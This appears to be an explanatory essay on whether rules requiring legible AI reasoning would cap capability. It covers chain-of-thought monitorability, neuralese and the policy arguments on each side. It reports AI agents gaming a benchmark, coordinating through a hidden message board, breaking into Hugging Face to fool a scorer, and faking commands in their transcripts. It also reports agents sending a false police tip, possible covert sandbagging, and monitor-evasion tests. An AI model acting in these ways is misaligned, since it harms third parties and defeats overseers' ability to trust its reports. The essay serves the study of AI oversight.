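# Whether requiring legible AI reasoning is a cap on AI capability

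## What a legibility requirement would demand, and what would count as a cap

A legibility requirement lets a developer build or use an AI system only if people can follow its reasoning well enough to judge it. The question is whether such a rule must at some point exclude the most capable systems. If so, it would amount to a cap on capability, or a soft pause, meaning a rule that doesn't order a halt but has the effect of one for the most capable systems. This question had little practical importance while the strongest systems wrote out much of their reasoning in ordinary language anyway, but that changed in 2026. Over the summer, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got into outside computer systems without permission (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026, *Suspicious Minds*). In September, a press report said that OpenAI's new Astra model does more of its reasoning before it writes anything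 down, which *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains for lay readers. In December, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, reported that many of the properties that let overseers watch an AI system are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

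The worry predates these events. In July 2025, some forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and elsewhere published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). The paper argued that the text a model writes for itself while working gives overseers a rare chance to catch an intention to misbehave. It called this chance fragile and asked developers to consider it when choosing how to build and train models. The threats it listed included new designs whose models might not need to put any of their thoughts into words.

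### How a reasoning model works

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer does a fixed amount of arithmetic on the numbers and mixes in information from earlier tokens. The stack outputs a probability for each possible next token. The software draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the stack again on the longer text. One run through the stack is called a forward pass, and the usual design is the Transformer.

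A model has a fixed number of layers, so one pass can carry out only a limited number of steps that depend on each other. A sixty-layer model can't complete five hundred steps in one pass if each step needs the result of the one before and there is no shortcut. But the model can write down an intermediate result as a token, which enters the bottom layer on the next pass, and continue the calculation from there. Korbak and colleagues point out that in a Transformer, this is the only way for information to get from the upper layers back to the lower ones. The text that builds up is the chain of thought, and a reasoning model is one that developers have trained to produce it at length before answering or acting.

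*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) makes this argument exact. It treats the model as a circuit of simple operations with at most two inputs each. Opaque serial depth is the number of operations on the longest path between one readable point and the next, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same thing. A toy network with one input, two layers of four units and one output has a depth of at most 9. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the upper bounds range from 4,490 to 11,662 at the longest text each model accepts. Text length has little effect on depth, and doubling it adds only 20 operations for the largest of the four models. Writing adds much more serial computation, because each written token allows another full pass through the model.

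Some theory supports the claim that hard tasks need written reasoning. Complexity theorists widely believe that certain problems a computer can solve in reasonable time cannot be solved by a shallow circuit of reasonable size. One is planning a course of action when the results of each action are uncertain. If that belief is right, a model of limited depth should struggle to do much planning in a single pass. But the theory concerns how depth must grow as problems grow, so it doesn't establish which tasks a particular model can do without writing out its reasoning.

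A model that has to write out its reasoning could still write it in a way people can't read. But people can mostly read it, because developers first train the model to predict human text, and it tends to go on using words in their ordinary senses. Korbak and colleagues use the term "externalized reasoning property" to mean that, for hard enough tasks, a Transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory, and that by default people can understand it. The chain of thought is still an incomplete record of the computation and can omit reasoning that mattered to the answer.

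### Opaque reasoning and recurrent depth

Opaque reasoning skips the written step. Designers can feed the list of numbers at the top of the stack straight back in at the bottom as the next "thought", without drawing a token. Meta's experimental COCONUT model works this way. One attraction is bandwidth. In a test model that Brown-Cohen and colleagues set up, a token is a choice among about 152,000 possibilities, or about 17 bits, while the internal state at the same position is a list of 2,048 numbers. But the model need not produce anything readable until the end. If the intermediate states count as unreadable, opaque depth is multiplied by the number of steps, so a thousand such steps in a model as deep as the largest Gemma 3 would raise the bound from under 12,000 to nearly 12 million. Opaque reasoning in a model built to do it at length is commonly called "neuralese".

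Recurrent depth is a milder change. The model passes the same text through its layers several times before it writes the next token. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI safety group Redwood Research, calculates the depth of such a model as the depth of one loop times the number of loops. Sixty layers run twice are therefore about as deep as an ordinary stack of 120, which is not unusual. Run twenty times, they would be about as deep as a stack of 1,200, which would be. According to Hashim, the commercial appeal is that a developer gets more performance out of a smaller and cheaper model. A looped model can still write a chain of thought and may still need one for long problems, though less often. There is therefore no clean break between today's models and neuralese, which makes it hard to draft a rule.

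### What people would have to be able to follow

A rule could ask for legibility in the design of the system, in the reasoning behind each result, or in the result itself.

If the design is legible, an inspector can establish how information moves through the system and where it has to pass through text, but may still not know why the system turned down a particular loan. If the reasoning is legible, someone can follow the steps that led to that decision, or to any other answer or action. A legible result is one that people can check without knowing where it came from. A mathematical proof is the clearest example, because its validity doesn't depend on how the model found it.

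An AI system's design, reasoning and results can differ in legibility. An ordinary Transformer whose chain of thought has drifted into a private shorthand has a legible design but illegible reasoning. A model that reasons entirely in neuralese might still produce a proof that any mathematician can read. Strictly speaking, a legibility requirement applies to the reasoning. Rules about design are an easier substitute. Rules about results can replace it where results are easy to check, but they are not much help with an agent that can delete a database before anyone has looked.

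Much of the policy discussion uses a looser notion, monitorability. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as how well overseers can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, its outputs and any other evidence. OpenAI already treats monitorability as a core part of its safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Yet in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) expect the company's models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), one frontier model typically reviews the actions and reasoning text of another.

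A system can be monitorable without being legible to people. Its actions may reveal its misconduct, or a machine monitor may detect what a human reader would miss. How much a rule excludes depends heavily on whether it requires legibility or monitorability. A system whose every step a person can follow is far harder to build than one whose serious misconduct some monitor will probably catch.

European practice so far addresses only the looser notion, and does not require it. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reports on monitorability are filed with the EU's AI Office. But according to the summary by the Dutch organisation ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning is only one of several mitigations that can count as appropriate, along with others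 such as filtering training data.

### Architecture rules and outcome rules

Drafters also have to decide what an enforcer would examine. An architecture rule bars named designs or training methods. It might, for example, prohibit training a general-purpose model with more than three times the opaque depth of a published reference model. Sheffield and colleagues designed their version of the measure so that an assessor can apply it before training begins, using the architecture, the training recipe and the planned deployment. They want companies to track and report the number, and do not propose a ban. The measure has some merit as a legal threshold, because no open-weight model that reasons in text scores above 17,000 on their version, and even fairly small latent-reasoning models would score far higher.

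The measure can mislead in both directions, however. It does not rise when training turns a chain of thought into gibberish, so a developer could obey the rule with an unreadable model. Sheffield and colleagues chose this deliberately, because nobody can predict gibberish from a model's plans. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, meanwhile, scores as unusually deep because it performs long runs of operations that each take very little compute. Sheffield and colleagues attribute this to a flaw in their definition.

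Deciding what counts as readable is harder still. DiffusionGemma is a Google model that drafts many tokens at once and revises the draft over a series of rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) puts the bound on its depth at 28.6 times that of the comparable ordinary Gemma model if what passes between rounds is unreadable, and at 1.1 times if it is readable. The threefold limit imagined above would therefore prohibit the model under the first assumption and allow it under the second, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit that no formal definition yet settles what counts as readable.

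An outcome rule sets a test and lets developers pass it by any method. For example, a developer might deploy an agent only if a monitor reading its chain of thought catches at least 95 of 100 attempts at covert sabotage. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) sketches how such a test could run. Testers give the model an ordinary main task and a harmful side task, and try to get it to carry out the side task unnoticed. They start with a simple prompt, then use an optimised one, then train the model to hide better. The less often it succeeds, the more monitorable it is. Korbak and colleagues had already recommended using monitorability scores in decisions about training and deployment. For instance, a developer whose model became harder to monitor during training might go back to an earlier version.

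Outcome rules also have problems. Someone has to build the model before anyone can test it. Researchers have not agreed which tasks to test on or how hard to push the model, and Korbak and colleagues concede that it is unclear how much monitorability would be enough for safety in a given field. The 95 in the example is arbitrary, and for now any real threshold would be partly arbitrary too.

An architecture rule forbids a design until lawmakers amend the text, even if someone learns to read the design before then. An outcome rule allows the same design as soon as it passes the legibility test. The claim that legibility rules cap capability may therefore be true only of architecture rules.

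### Four effects, one of which is a cap

A rule's effect on capability is the difference between the best system developers could build without it and the best they could build under it. Let A(c, t) be the highest capability achievable at cost c and date t without the rule, and R(c, t) the highest achievable with it. The rule only removes options, so R never exceeds A, leaving aside any research the rule might prompt. Whether the rule counts as a cap depends on how the gap between A and R varies with cost and date.

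| Effect | With the rule in force | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | Some level stays out of reach at any cost and on any date, though other developers pass it | R(c, t) ≤ M always, while A(c, t) eventually exceeds M |
| Tax | Every level stays within reach on the same date, at a higher cost | R(kc, t) = A(c, t), with k > 1 |
| Delay | Every level stays within reach at the same cost, but later | R(c, t + d) = A(c, t), with d > 0 |
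| Selective exclusion | Some uses or designs drop out and the rest go on as before | R = A outside the excluded uses or designs |

A ban on neuralese only in credit decisions would be a selective exclusion. A ban on looped models would also be one if ordinary models can do the same work at the same cost. If looped models were the cheapest way to do that work, the ban would also be a tax.

*Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), by Guan, Wang and colleagues, reports that a developer could replace a large model running at low reasoning effort with a smaller model running at higher effort. Capability would stay the same and monitorability would improve, but the computing bill would rise. That increase is a monitorability tax. The exchange works because the large model is running at low effort, so it doesn't show what happens when the best available model is already running at maximum effort, which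 is where a cap would appear if there is one.

A tax can be restated as a delay, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability tends to fall. Suppose the level costs C today and the cost falls by a factor g each year. A developer with budget B gets there when C/g^t = B, which takes ln(C/B) / ln g years. If compliance multiplies the cost by k, the developer has to wait until kC/g^t = B, which takes ln(kC/B) / ln g years. Subtracting one from the other gives

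delay = ln k / ln g years.

The budget and the starting cost both drop out. With k = 2 and g = 3, the delay is about 0.63 years, or 7.6 months. All the values of k and g used here are illustrative. A tenfold tax with the same g would mean a delay of about 25 months. If costs fell by a factor of only 1.5 a year, doubling the cost would mean a delay of about 20 months. Any given tax causes a shorter delay when costs fall faster.

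The formula's result depends heavily on the assumption that k is the same at every level of capability, but legible reasoning may get relatively more expensive as systems improve. Suppose k starts at 1 and doubles with each year of progress at the unrestricted frontier. Developers under the rule would then reach in about year 1.63n what unrestricted developers reach in year n, and after ten years of frontier progress the lag would be more than six years. Every level would still arrive eventually, so this is not a ceiling, though "tax" starts to understate the delay. The formula also assumes that the cost of legible systems falls as fast as the cost of the others. If it stopped falling while still above what anyone could pay, the tax would in practice be a ceiling.

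Strictly speaking, only a ceiling is a cap, but people who argue about legibility often use "cap" for all four effects, and slogans make this easy. O'Keefe and Winter head their article with the line "Advances in AI capabilities cannot come at the expense of AI scrutability." A reader could agree with that and mean paying a fifth more for computing, waiting eight months, barring some designs from some uses, or permanently stopping AI capability at the highest level people can still follow.

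Delays and ceilings are also hard to tell apart early on. The best lawful systems may stop improving in the first months of a rule under either, and a long enough delay is a soft pause whatever happens afterwards. Researchers can measure a tax because it shows up in current costs. The claim that there is a ceiling covers every future budget and date, so no measurement on this year's models could establish it without a further argument that legible reasoning can support only so much capability.

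## The case for supporting the rule because it limits capability

Some people expect a legibility requirement to hold back the most capable systems and would support it for that reason. Different writers have contributed different parts of the case. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. People can oversee an AI system only to the extent that they understand what it is doing and why.
2. A capable system becomes much more dangerous once it passes what its overseers can follow.
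3. A legibility requirement would stop development at about that point and no earlier.
4. The limit would lift when understanding caught up.
5. Legislators may find such a rule easier to pass than a pause.

Peter McCluskey, an investor and blogger, came to the idea in 2023 while looking for an alternative to a pause. He started from the popular demand that lenders be able to explain why their software rejected an applicant. He had little sympathy for that demand, which he attributed largely to rejected applicants wanting someone to blame, and he didn't think it justified the risk of crippling AI progress. But he thought a law based on it might also reduce the danger from rogue AI.

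McCluskey's proposal predates today's reasoning models and doesn't depend on a chain of thought. Testers would change something in the input and see whether the answer changed, with specialised and well-vetted AI systems helping to choose what to change. If a model had to decide whether a plant in a photograph was a bush or a tree, altering one pixel at a time would produce a list too long to read, but altering the plant's apparent height might explain a good deal. For the question "do you plan to take over the world?", McCluskey wanted testers to alter the system's own estimate of whether it would succeed. He didn't know whether this was feasible, and he worried that raising the estimate might prompt the system to try.

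McCluskey expected that requiring explanations would most burden systems that think in inhuman concepts, so the rule might slow risky designs more than safe ones. He also conceded that it "might come close to being a ban on AI progress". He thought any such law would probably either be broad enough to block valuable software or have loopholes that defeated its purpose. He was enthusiastic when he began writing but ended with a lukewarm endorsement.

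Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, is more willing to accept a full stop. He was writing in September 2026 about OpenAI's Astra, after experts had warned that its design could make future agents harder to monitor (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*). Mowshowitz argues that if people can no longer reliably monitor AI systems above a certain size, they should pause and not build the larger ones. He thought a pause was premature at the time. But he would consider one clearly justified if rapid progress and the current level of alignment trouble (systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend) both continued and effective monitoring was also lost.

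Whether a monitorability test limits capability depends largely on why models are getting harder to monitor. OpenAI attributes Astra's lower monitorability mainly to its greater capability and says that recurrent depth contributed little. Mowshowitz doubts that capability explains the whole decline and thinks everyone should hope it doesn't. If a design choice or training method is responsible, developers can reverse it, at worst losing some performance or efficiency. If greater capability itself makes models harder to monitor, no change of architecture will solve the problem, and the test will limit capability.

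### What readable reasoning contributed to the Hugging Face investigation

The most detailed recent evidence that oversight depends on understanding comes from the attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation and break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. But some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents stuck on these began looking for ways to cheat. They discovered they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and Ryan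 Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included their raw reasoning.

A log of actions would have established that the agents broke into Hugging Face, but the evidence for their motive came from their reasoning. The agents already had a way to work out the benchmark's answers, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any answer obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mostly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Someone who saw only the log could easily have guessed that they wanted the answers. METR also found that the agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway, partly from a general inclination to help their peers. These findings affect what a developer should fix, because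 locking up the answers would have done little about agents that knew they were breaking the rules and carried on.

The agents' reasoning was also useful because the action log was not fully reliable. Some agents developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. The investigators found faked commands in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small and obvious tests. The agents showed little interest in disguising their chains of thought, so the investigators could see their interest in tampering. Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. It would have been very hard to judge their motives from a record of commands that they were trying to falsify. Greenblatt said in September that opaque reasoning would have greatly undermined the investigation. Agents able to reason at length in private could have planned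 a much more elaborate false record without leaving any sign of the plan.

However, a strict requirement that people be able to follow the reasoning might already exclude large groups of agents, even if every agent wrote in plain English. The incident's transcripts alone came to about as much text as 10,000 novels, according to Semafor, and no human team could have read them in the time available. The investigators therefore delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that made up about 5% of the agents in the incident. It made errors that took them some time to catch, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. METR could not rule out that it had lied. Given enough context, people could in principle follow an individual passage, but they couldn't follow the whole incident unaided.

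Still, the episode supports the claim that oversight depends on understanding, at least for questions about motive. It also suggests why the claim would matter more with stronger systems. Delaney, Guest and Araujo argue in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* that monitoring could become increasingly important as people use AI where more is at stake. Safety testing also depends on understanding. OpenAI has acknowledged that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly on a test. A developer in that position can't be sure that a reassuring test result reflects what the model can do.

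### Accountability and the burden of proof

Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter reach a similar conclusion on legal grounds. They argue that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and they describe incidents including an attack by OpenAI agents on the software service RubyGems in May and a false tip that Anthropic agents submitted to a real police department. A person's legal responsibility often depends on what they knew and intended, which courts infer from letters, messages and testimony. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent to this evidence is probably the chain of thought. Without it, a court could still establish that an agent sent a false tip, but would find it much harder to tell whether the agent made a mistake or deliberately deceived the police, or whether the developer should have foreseen it.

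This concern extends earlier work on what the law should expect of AI agents. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) discusses agents that can do computer-based tasks as well as human experts, and calls for developers to design them to obey human laws. Somebody has to be able to check whether an agent does obey. Existing US state laws only partly provide for this. They require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what evidence developers must keep, as *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out. A duty to preserve transcripts would fill some of that gap with little loss of capability, but it would be much less useful if the transcripts stopped containing the reasoning.

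Taken literally, the line about scrutability at the top of O'Keefe and Winter's article would rule out any model that was harder to scrutinise than its predecessor, whatever else the model could do. Astra would fail that standard on OpenAI's own measurements. But the accountability argument requires only enough evidence to assign responsibility, and for many harms the agent's actions and the developer's records might provide it.

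Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, favours "red lines" that no AI system may cross, such as copying itself without permission or breaking into other computers. He wants developers to show in advance that their systems won't cross these lines, and he doesn't think they should be excused because they don't understand their systems well enough to do so. Regulators wouldn't let a company run a nuclear reactor if it couldn't explain why the reactor was safe, and they wouldn't relax that rule because the company found reactors hard to understand.

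Russell's argument addresses the complaint that a legibility requirement is unfair because the best systems can't meet it. He thinks developers aren't entitled to assurance that the most capable system will be lawful. But he asks for evidence of safety, and a chain of thought is only one possible source of it. He would accept a mathematical guarantee about an opaque system if anyone could produce one, and a model that wrote out its reasoning in full might still not meet his standard. His argument supports putting the burden of proof on developers, but it doesn't settle whether they should have to prove legibility.

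### Limiting capability through the design

The proposals so far would have a regulator impose the limit on capability from outside, but Conjecture, a London AI company, proposed in 2023 to build it into the system. Its plan, called "Cognitive Emulation", was to build AI from parts that reason in recognisably human ways and to use as little opaque computation as possible. Such a system might do what a competent person could do, faster or many times over, but its users would know roughly what it could and couldn't manage. These limits were supposed to make the system safe, and Conjecture did not claim that it would also have good values. People could set the limits only because they understood the system's reasoning.

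Supporters who make this argument intend the rule to limit capability. If every step is one that a person could have taken, the system can't use reasoning that no person could follow. It could still achieve a lot, since people have built most of science through such steps, but others could check how it reached its results.

Conjecture published a roadmap for Cognitive Emulation at the end of 2024, but the leading models of 2026 come from companies that continued to scale up large trained networks. Even if Cognitive Emulation could have worked, this suggests that a developer who accepts the bounds voluntarily falls behind those who don't, which is a reason to make the bounds compulsory. *What is neuralese?*, a post from September 2026, applies the same reasoning to recurrent depth and sees no reason why companies would stop short of full neuralese without "regulations with teeth" or a revolt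 by their own employees.

### A limit that lifts, and a law that might pass

Supporters can present the rule as gentler than a ban because it can include a condition for its own removal. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has already written a voluntary version. Its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) advises developers to prefer, all else being equal, designs that need written reasoning until interpretability methods offer a similar level of insight. Interpretability is the study of what a model's internal numbers represent. If researchers learned to read those numbers well enough, the reason for preferring written reasoning would disappear. A binding rule could contain the same condition, or it could be an outcome rule, like the gate that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic favours. *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* discusses that gate.

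A moratorium with a fixed end date gives developers little reason to do anything except wait. Under a legibility requirement, they must explain a stronger model before they can sell it, so money that would have gone into capability should move into understanding. McCluskey saw large potential benefits in pressing developers to look for what their systems believe, despite some risk that they would falsely claim to have found it. Understanding might never catch up, in which case the limit would be permanent. Someone who holds Mowshowitz's view could accept that, since being unable to monitor such systems would remain a reason not to build them.

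The political part of the case is weaker. A demand to know why a machine made a decision is familiar, and people can support it without believing in rogue AI. It also has support within the industry. Researchers at OpenAI responded to the Astra reports by calling for a shared commitment among the companies to avoid neuralese, and OpenAI says it will not accept a loss of monitorability beyond some unspecified limit unless it has new ways to demonstrate alignment. The same companies would probably be less comfortable with a proposal that they stop.

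But McCluskey himself thought that strong explainability laws, like every other useful AI law, were politically out of reach in 2023. He wanted a proposal ready for the aftermath of some unexpected alarm, and thought that an alarm big enough to move the United States would probably persuade China too. The incidents of 2026 may have been such an alarm. If so, they seem to have helped more drastic proposals as well. In September, Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence outright. *AI 185 preference cascade* treats this as a sign of how quickly the range of acceptable opinion had widened. Introducing a bill is far from passing one, but it has become harder to defend the claim that only the indirect route is open.

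A legibility rule might be easy to pass mainly because legislators hadn't noticed that it would cap capability. Companies would have little reason to fight it while their best models complied, but strong reason once it stopped a release. They could then say, with some justice, that nobody had voted for a cap. Mowshowitz makes a related point about legal bans on particular techniques, which he thinks have all the problems of a full pause on a smaller scale.

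### Whether danger begins where understanding ends

The step most open to attack is the claim that a system becomes dangerous at about the point where people can no longer follow it, because either could happen well before the other.

The Hugging Face incident shows that AI systems can cause harm before their reasoning becomes unreadable. Roughly 700 agents took part in a break-in over several days, and their reasoning was readable throughout. A rule that allowed every legible system would have allowed these agents. A system can also be impossible to follow and pose no such danger. Few people could say why a strong chess program prefers one move to another, but the program can only play chess. And there may be no single point at which understanding fails. Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor in some tests and about as easy in others, so a regulator would have to decide where to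 set the threshold.

Supporters have a fair answer to each of these objections. They can restrict the rule to general-purpose systems that act in the world, which excludes the chess program. They also don't have to claim that legible systems are safe. Korbak and colleagues presented readable reasoning as an imperfect safeguard from the start, and Mowshowitz's conditions for a pause are sufficient ones, so there could be other reasons to stop sooner. After the Hugging Face attack, readable reasoning let investigators find out what had happened and why. If the system had been opaque, the same break-in might have happened and the developer might have known much less about how to prevent another.

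The claim also becomes more defensible if supporters give up the idea of two matching points and talk about expected harm. Suppose a system makes *a* harmful attempts, overseers catch a share *m* of them in time, and each attempt they miss does damage *h*. Then

expected harm = a × (1 − m) × h.

If overseers catch 95 of 100 attempts, 5 get through. If they catch only 50, then 50 get through, and expected harm is ten times as high even though the system's capabilities haven't changed. If the newer system can also do twice the damage with each attempt, expected harm is twenty times as high. These numbers are illustrative. The argument requires danger to rise steeply as understanding declines, which it does whenever *h* is large. It doesn't require danger to begin where understanding ends.

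On this version, though, a fixed pass mark would not hold risk constant. Each time the possible damage doubled, overseers would have to halve the share of attempts they missed. After five doublings, a pass mark of 95% would have to become about 99.8%. The test would get harder to pass as systems became more capable, which is also when OpenAI expects its models to become harder to monitor. A supporter who wants constant risk is therefore asking for something much closer to a cap on capability than a fixed test would be.

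An opponent can answer that *a* need not stay the same. If developers train systems that seldom attempt anything harmful, overseers can miss a larger share of the attempts without letting more harm through, and the pass mark need not rise. OpenAI takes roughly this position when it calls Astra's underlying alignment the main protection against harm and monitoring an additional layer. But Mowshowitz points out that part of OpenAI's evidence for Astra's alignment comes from monitoring its chain of thought. A low count of harmful attempts is reassuring only if overseers would have noticed any others. As *m* falls, the estimate of *a* also becomes less reliable, and a developer could believe that a system was well behaved largely because nobody could see what it was doing.

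## The case for opposing the rule because it limits capability

Some opponents of a legibility requirement agree with its supporters that it would hold back the most capable systems, and oppose it for that reason. They argue that the rule would deny people benefits, hold machines to a standard that people don't meet, and leave those who obey it behind those who don't. Some add that the law would come to depend on a kind of readable reasoning that won't last.

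### Lost benefits

The best-known example comes from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning. In February 2020 he asked his Twitter followers to imagine that they had cancer and had to choose between an AI surgeon that succeeded 90% of the time but couldn't explain how it worked and a human surgeon who succeeded 80% of the time. He then asked whether they wanted the AI surgeon to be illegal.

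If an AI surgeon cures 900 of every 1,000 patients and a human surgeon cures 800, a law that bars the AI because it can't explain its reasoning doubles the number of uncured patients from 100 to 200. The only benefit to the additional 100 is having a surgeon who can discuss the operation with them.

David Weinberger, a senior researcher at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, had made the argument in a general form two years earlier in his *Wired* op-ed *Don't Make AI Artificially Stupid in the Name of Transparency* (2018). At the time, some commentators were predicting that European data law would outlaw deep learning. According to Quartz, a longer version of the essay points out that when people build a model, they limit the variables to a number that a human mind can handle. Deep-learning systems don't need that limit. People use them because they can deal with complexity and nuance, so simplifying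 one until a person can follow it removes the reason for using it.

The philosopher Alex John London applied similar reasoning to medicine in 2019. He argued that doctors have never met the standard that critics want to impose on machines. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and after half a century of treating mood disorders with lithium they still weren't sure why it helped. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, but a series of clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. London called a general preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" when there was no firm evidence of an offsetting benefit to patients.

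London wanted regulators to approve each black-box system for a specific task, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers would first have to test it against standard care in trials that measure patient outcomes, and hospitals would keep auditing it afterwards. He discussed a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives but rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Hospitals usually sent those patients straight to intensive care, which is why fewer of them died. The researchers chose a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replied that the network was right about who would die under standard care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needed care. That is a fair answer, but somebody has to notice the mistake, and researchers who can read the model may do so before a trial begins.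 A trial might reveal it only after some patients had gone without intensive care.

Critics of the surgeon example have mostly attacked its averages. Hinton's figures assume that a treatment works about equally well for everyone, which Blunt, in *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average*, says is rarely true in surgery or cancer care. In *The AI/ML Wars* (2022), on the blog Error Statistics, the philosopher Deborah Mayo suggests that the human surgeon may be getting the most difficult patients. That could reverse the result, as these invented figures show:

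| | AI surgeon | Human surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 855 cures in 900 (95%) | 392 cures in 400 (98%) |
| Hard cases | 45 cures in 100 (45%) | 408 cures in 600 (68%) |
| All cases | 900 cures in 1,000 (90%) | 800 cures in 1,000 (80%) |

Here the human is better at both kinds of case and looks worse overall only because the two surgeons get different mixes of patients. If the AI took over the human's 1,000 patients, it would cure about 650 of them, 150 fewer than the human did.

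But averages can also understate the harm of a ban. The computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates suspects that an AI surgeon would do best on standard cases and a human on unusual ones. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 patients are standard cases and 200 are unusual. The AI cures 97% of the first group and 62% of the second, or 900 in all, while the human cures 80% of each. If every patient goes to the better surgeon for their case, 936 are cured, which is 136 more than if the AI were banned. Sorting the patients requires good data on where each surgeon fails, but not an explanation of how the AI reasons. In *Una dicotomía engañosa y una paradoja ética* (2021), Baeza-Yates says he would prefer a human surgeon with AI support. He concludes that the AI surgeon should probably be legal, under strict rules on training data, tests for bias, warnings about when not to use it, and some level of explanation.

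A better reply is that the choice Hinton describes seldom comes up, because a model that people can read is often about as accurate. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed set of data differed by at most 1%, or 10 cases in 1,000. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm could.

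Rudin's other main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, but three rules about age, sex and past offences did about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. However, Rudin says that experts designed COMPAS from surveys and that it would probably be readable if its owner published it. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the courts gained no accuracy by using a secret model, but weaker evidence that three rules could match a large neural network.

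Rudin makes her claim mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age, income and number of convictions. She accepts that deep learning has brought major gains for images, though she thinks developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. She doesn't discuss general-purpose models, and her reasons don't easily apply to them. An interpretable model in her sense usually obeys constraints that experts have chosen for one domain. Nobody has a short list of meaningful columns for writing software or proving theorems, and a model that does both has no single domain to take constraints from.

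The law Rudin proposes is also much milder than a legibility requirement. For certain high-stakes decisions, it would forbid a black box only where an interpretable model performs equally well. Hinton's AI surgeon would stay legal until somebody built an interpretable one that also succeeded 90% of the time. Such a law isn't a cap, because it can't lower the best available performance. For the same reason, it would do little for anyone who wants to stop a frontier model that has no interpretable equal.

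Her reply therefore works well for credit scores and bail decisions but does not answer the lost-benefit argument for frontier models. The argument has a different weakness there, which is that success is hard to measure. Hinton could give his surgeon a success rate because someone can count cured patients. An agent that takes on almost any task has no comparable figure, and a capable one might behave differently in a test than in use. Careful testing, which London proposes instead of explanation, is therefore least reliable for the systems that most worry supporters of the rule.

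Hinton has since become one of the best-known people warning about those systems. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. That May, Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that he had suddenly changed his mind about whether machines would become more intelligent than people, and asking "How do we survive that?" Fortune later reported his warning that AI systems might come to act in ways people can't control. Someone can hold these views and still want the AI surgeon to be legal, since a machine that only operates on tumours won't take over. But then the surgeon is a poor guide to how the law should treat general-purpose agents.

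### People can't fully explain themselves either

People can't say how they recognise a handwritten number. Hinton uses this example in the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives* to answer doctors who worry about black boxes. London makes a similar point about clinical judgement, which depends on a doctor's mental associations that others often can't inspect. Opponents ask why society should demand more of a machine that makes fewer mistakes when it lets people whose reasoning can't be inspected make life-and-death decisions.

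In *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, Slosser and Olsen (2025) defend a version of what legal scholars call the universal inscrutability argument. They argue that nobody knows in mechanical detail how either a brain or a language model reaches a legal decision. The law already has standards for explaining such decisions, and in their view a machine that meets those standards shouldn't have to do more.

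The usual reply is that people can be held accountable without anyone seeing inside their heads. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* accepts that the brain is a black box but notes that we can talk with a person and probe their decision. Sarid and Ben-Zvi, two critics of the inscrutability argument, say that administrative law is concerned with the reasons an official actually considered. Courts and citizens routinely ask officials for those reasons and judge the decision by the answers.

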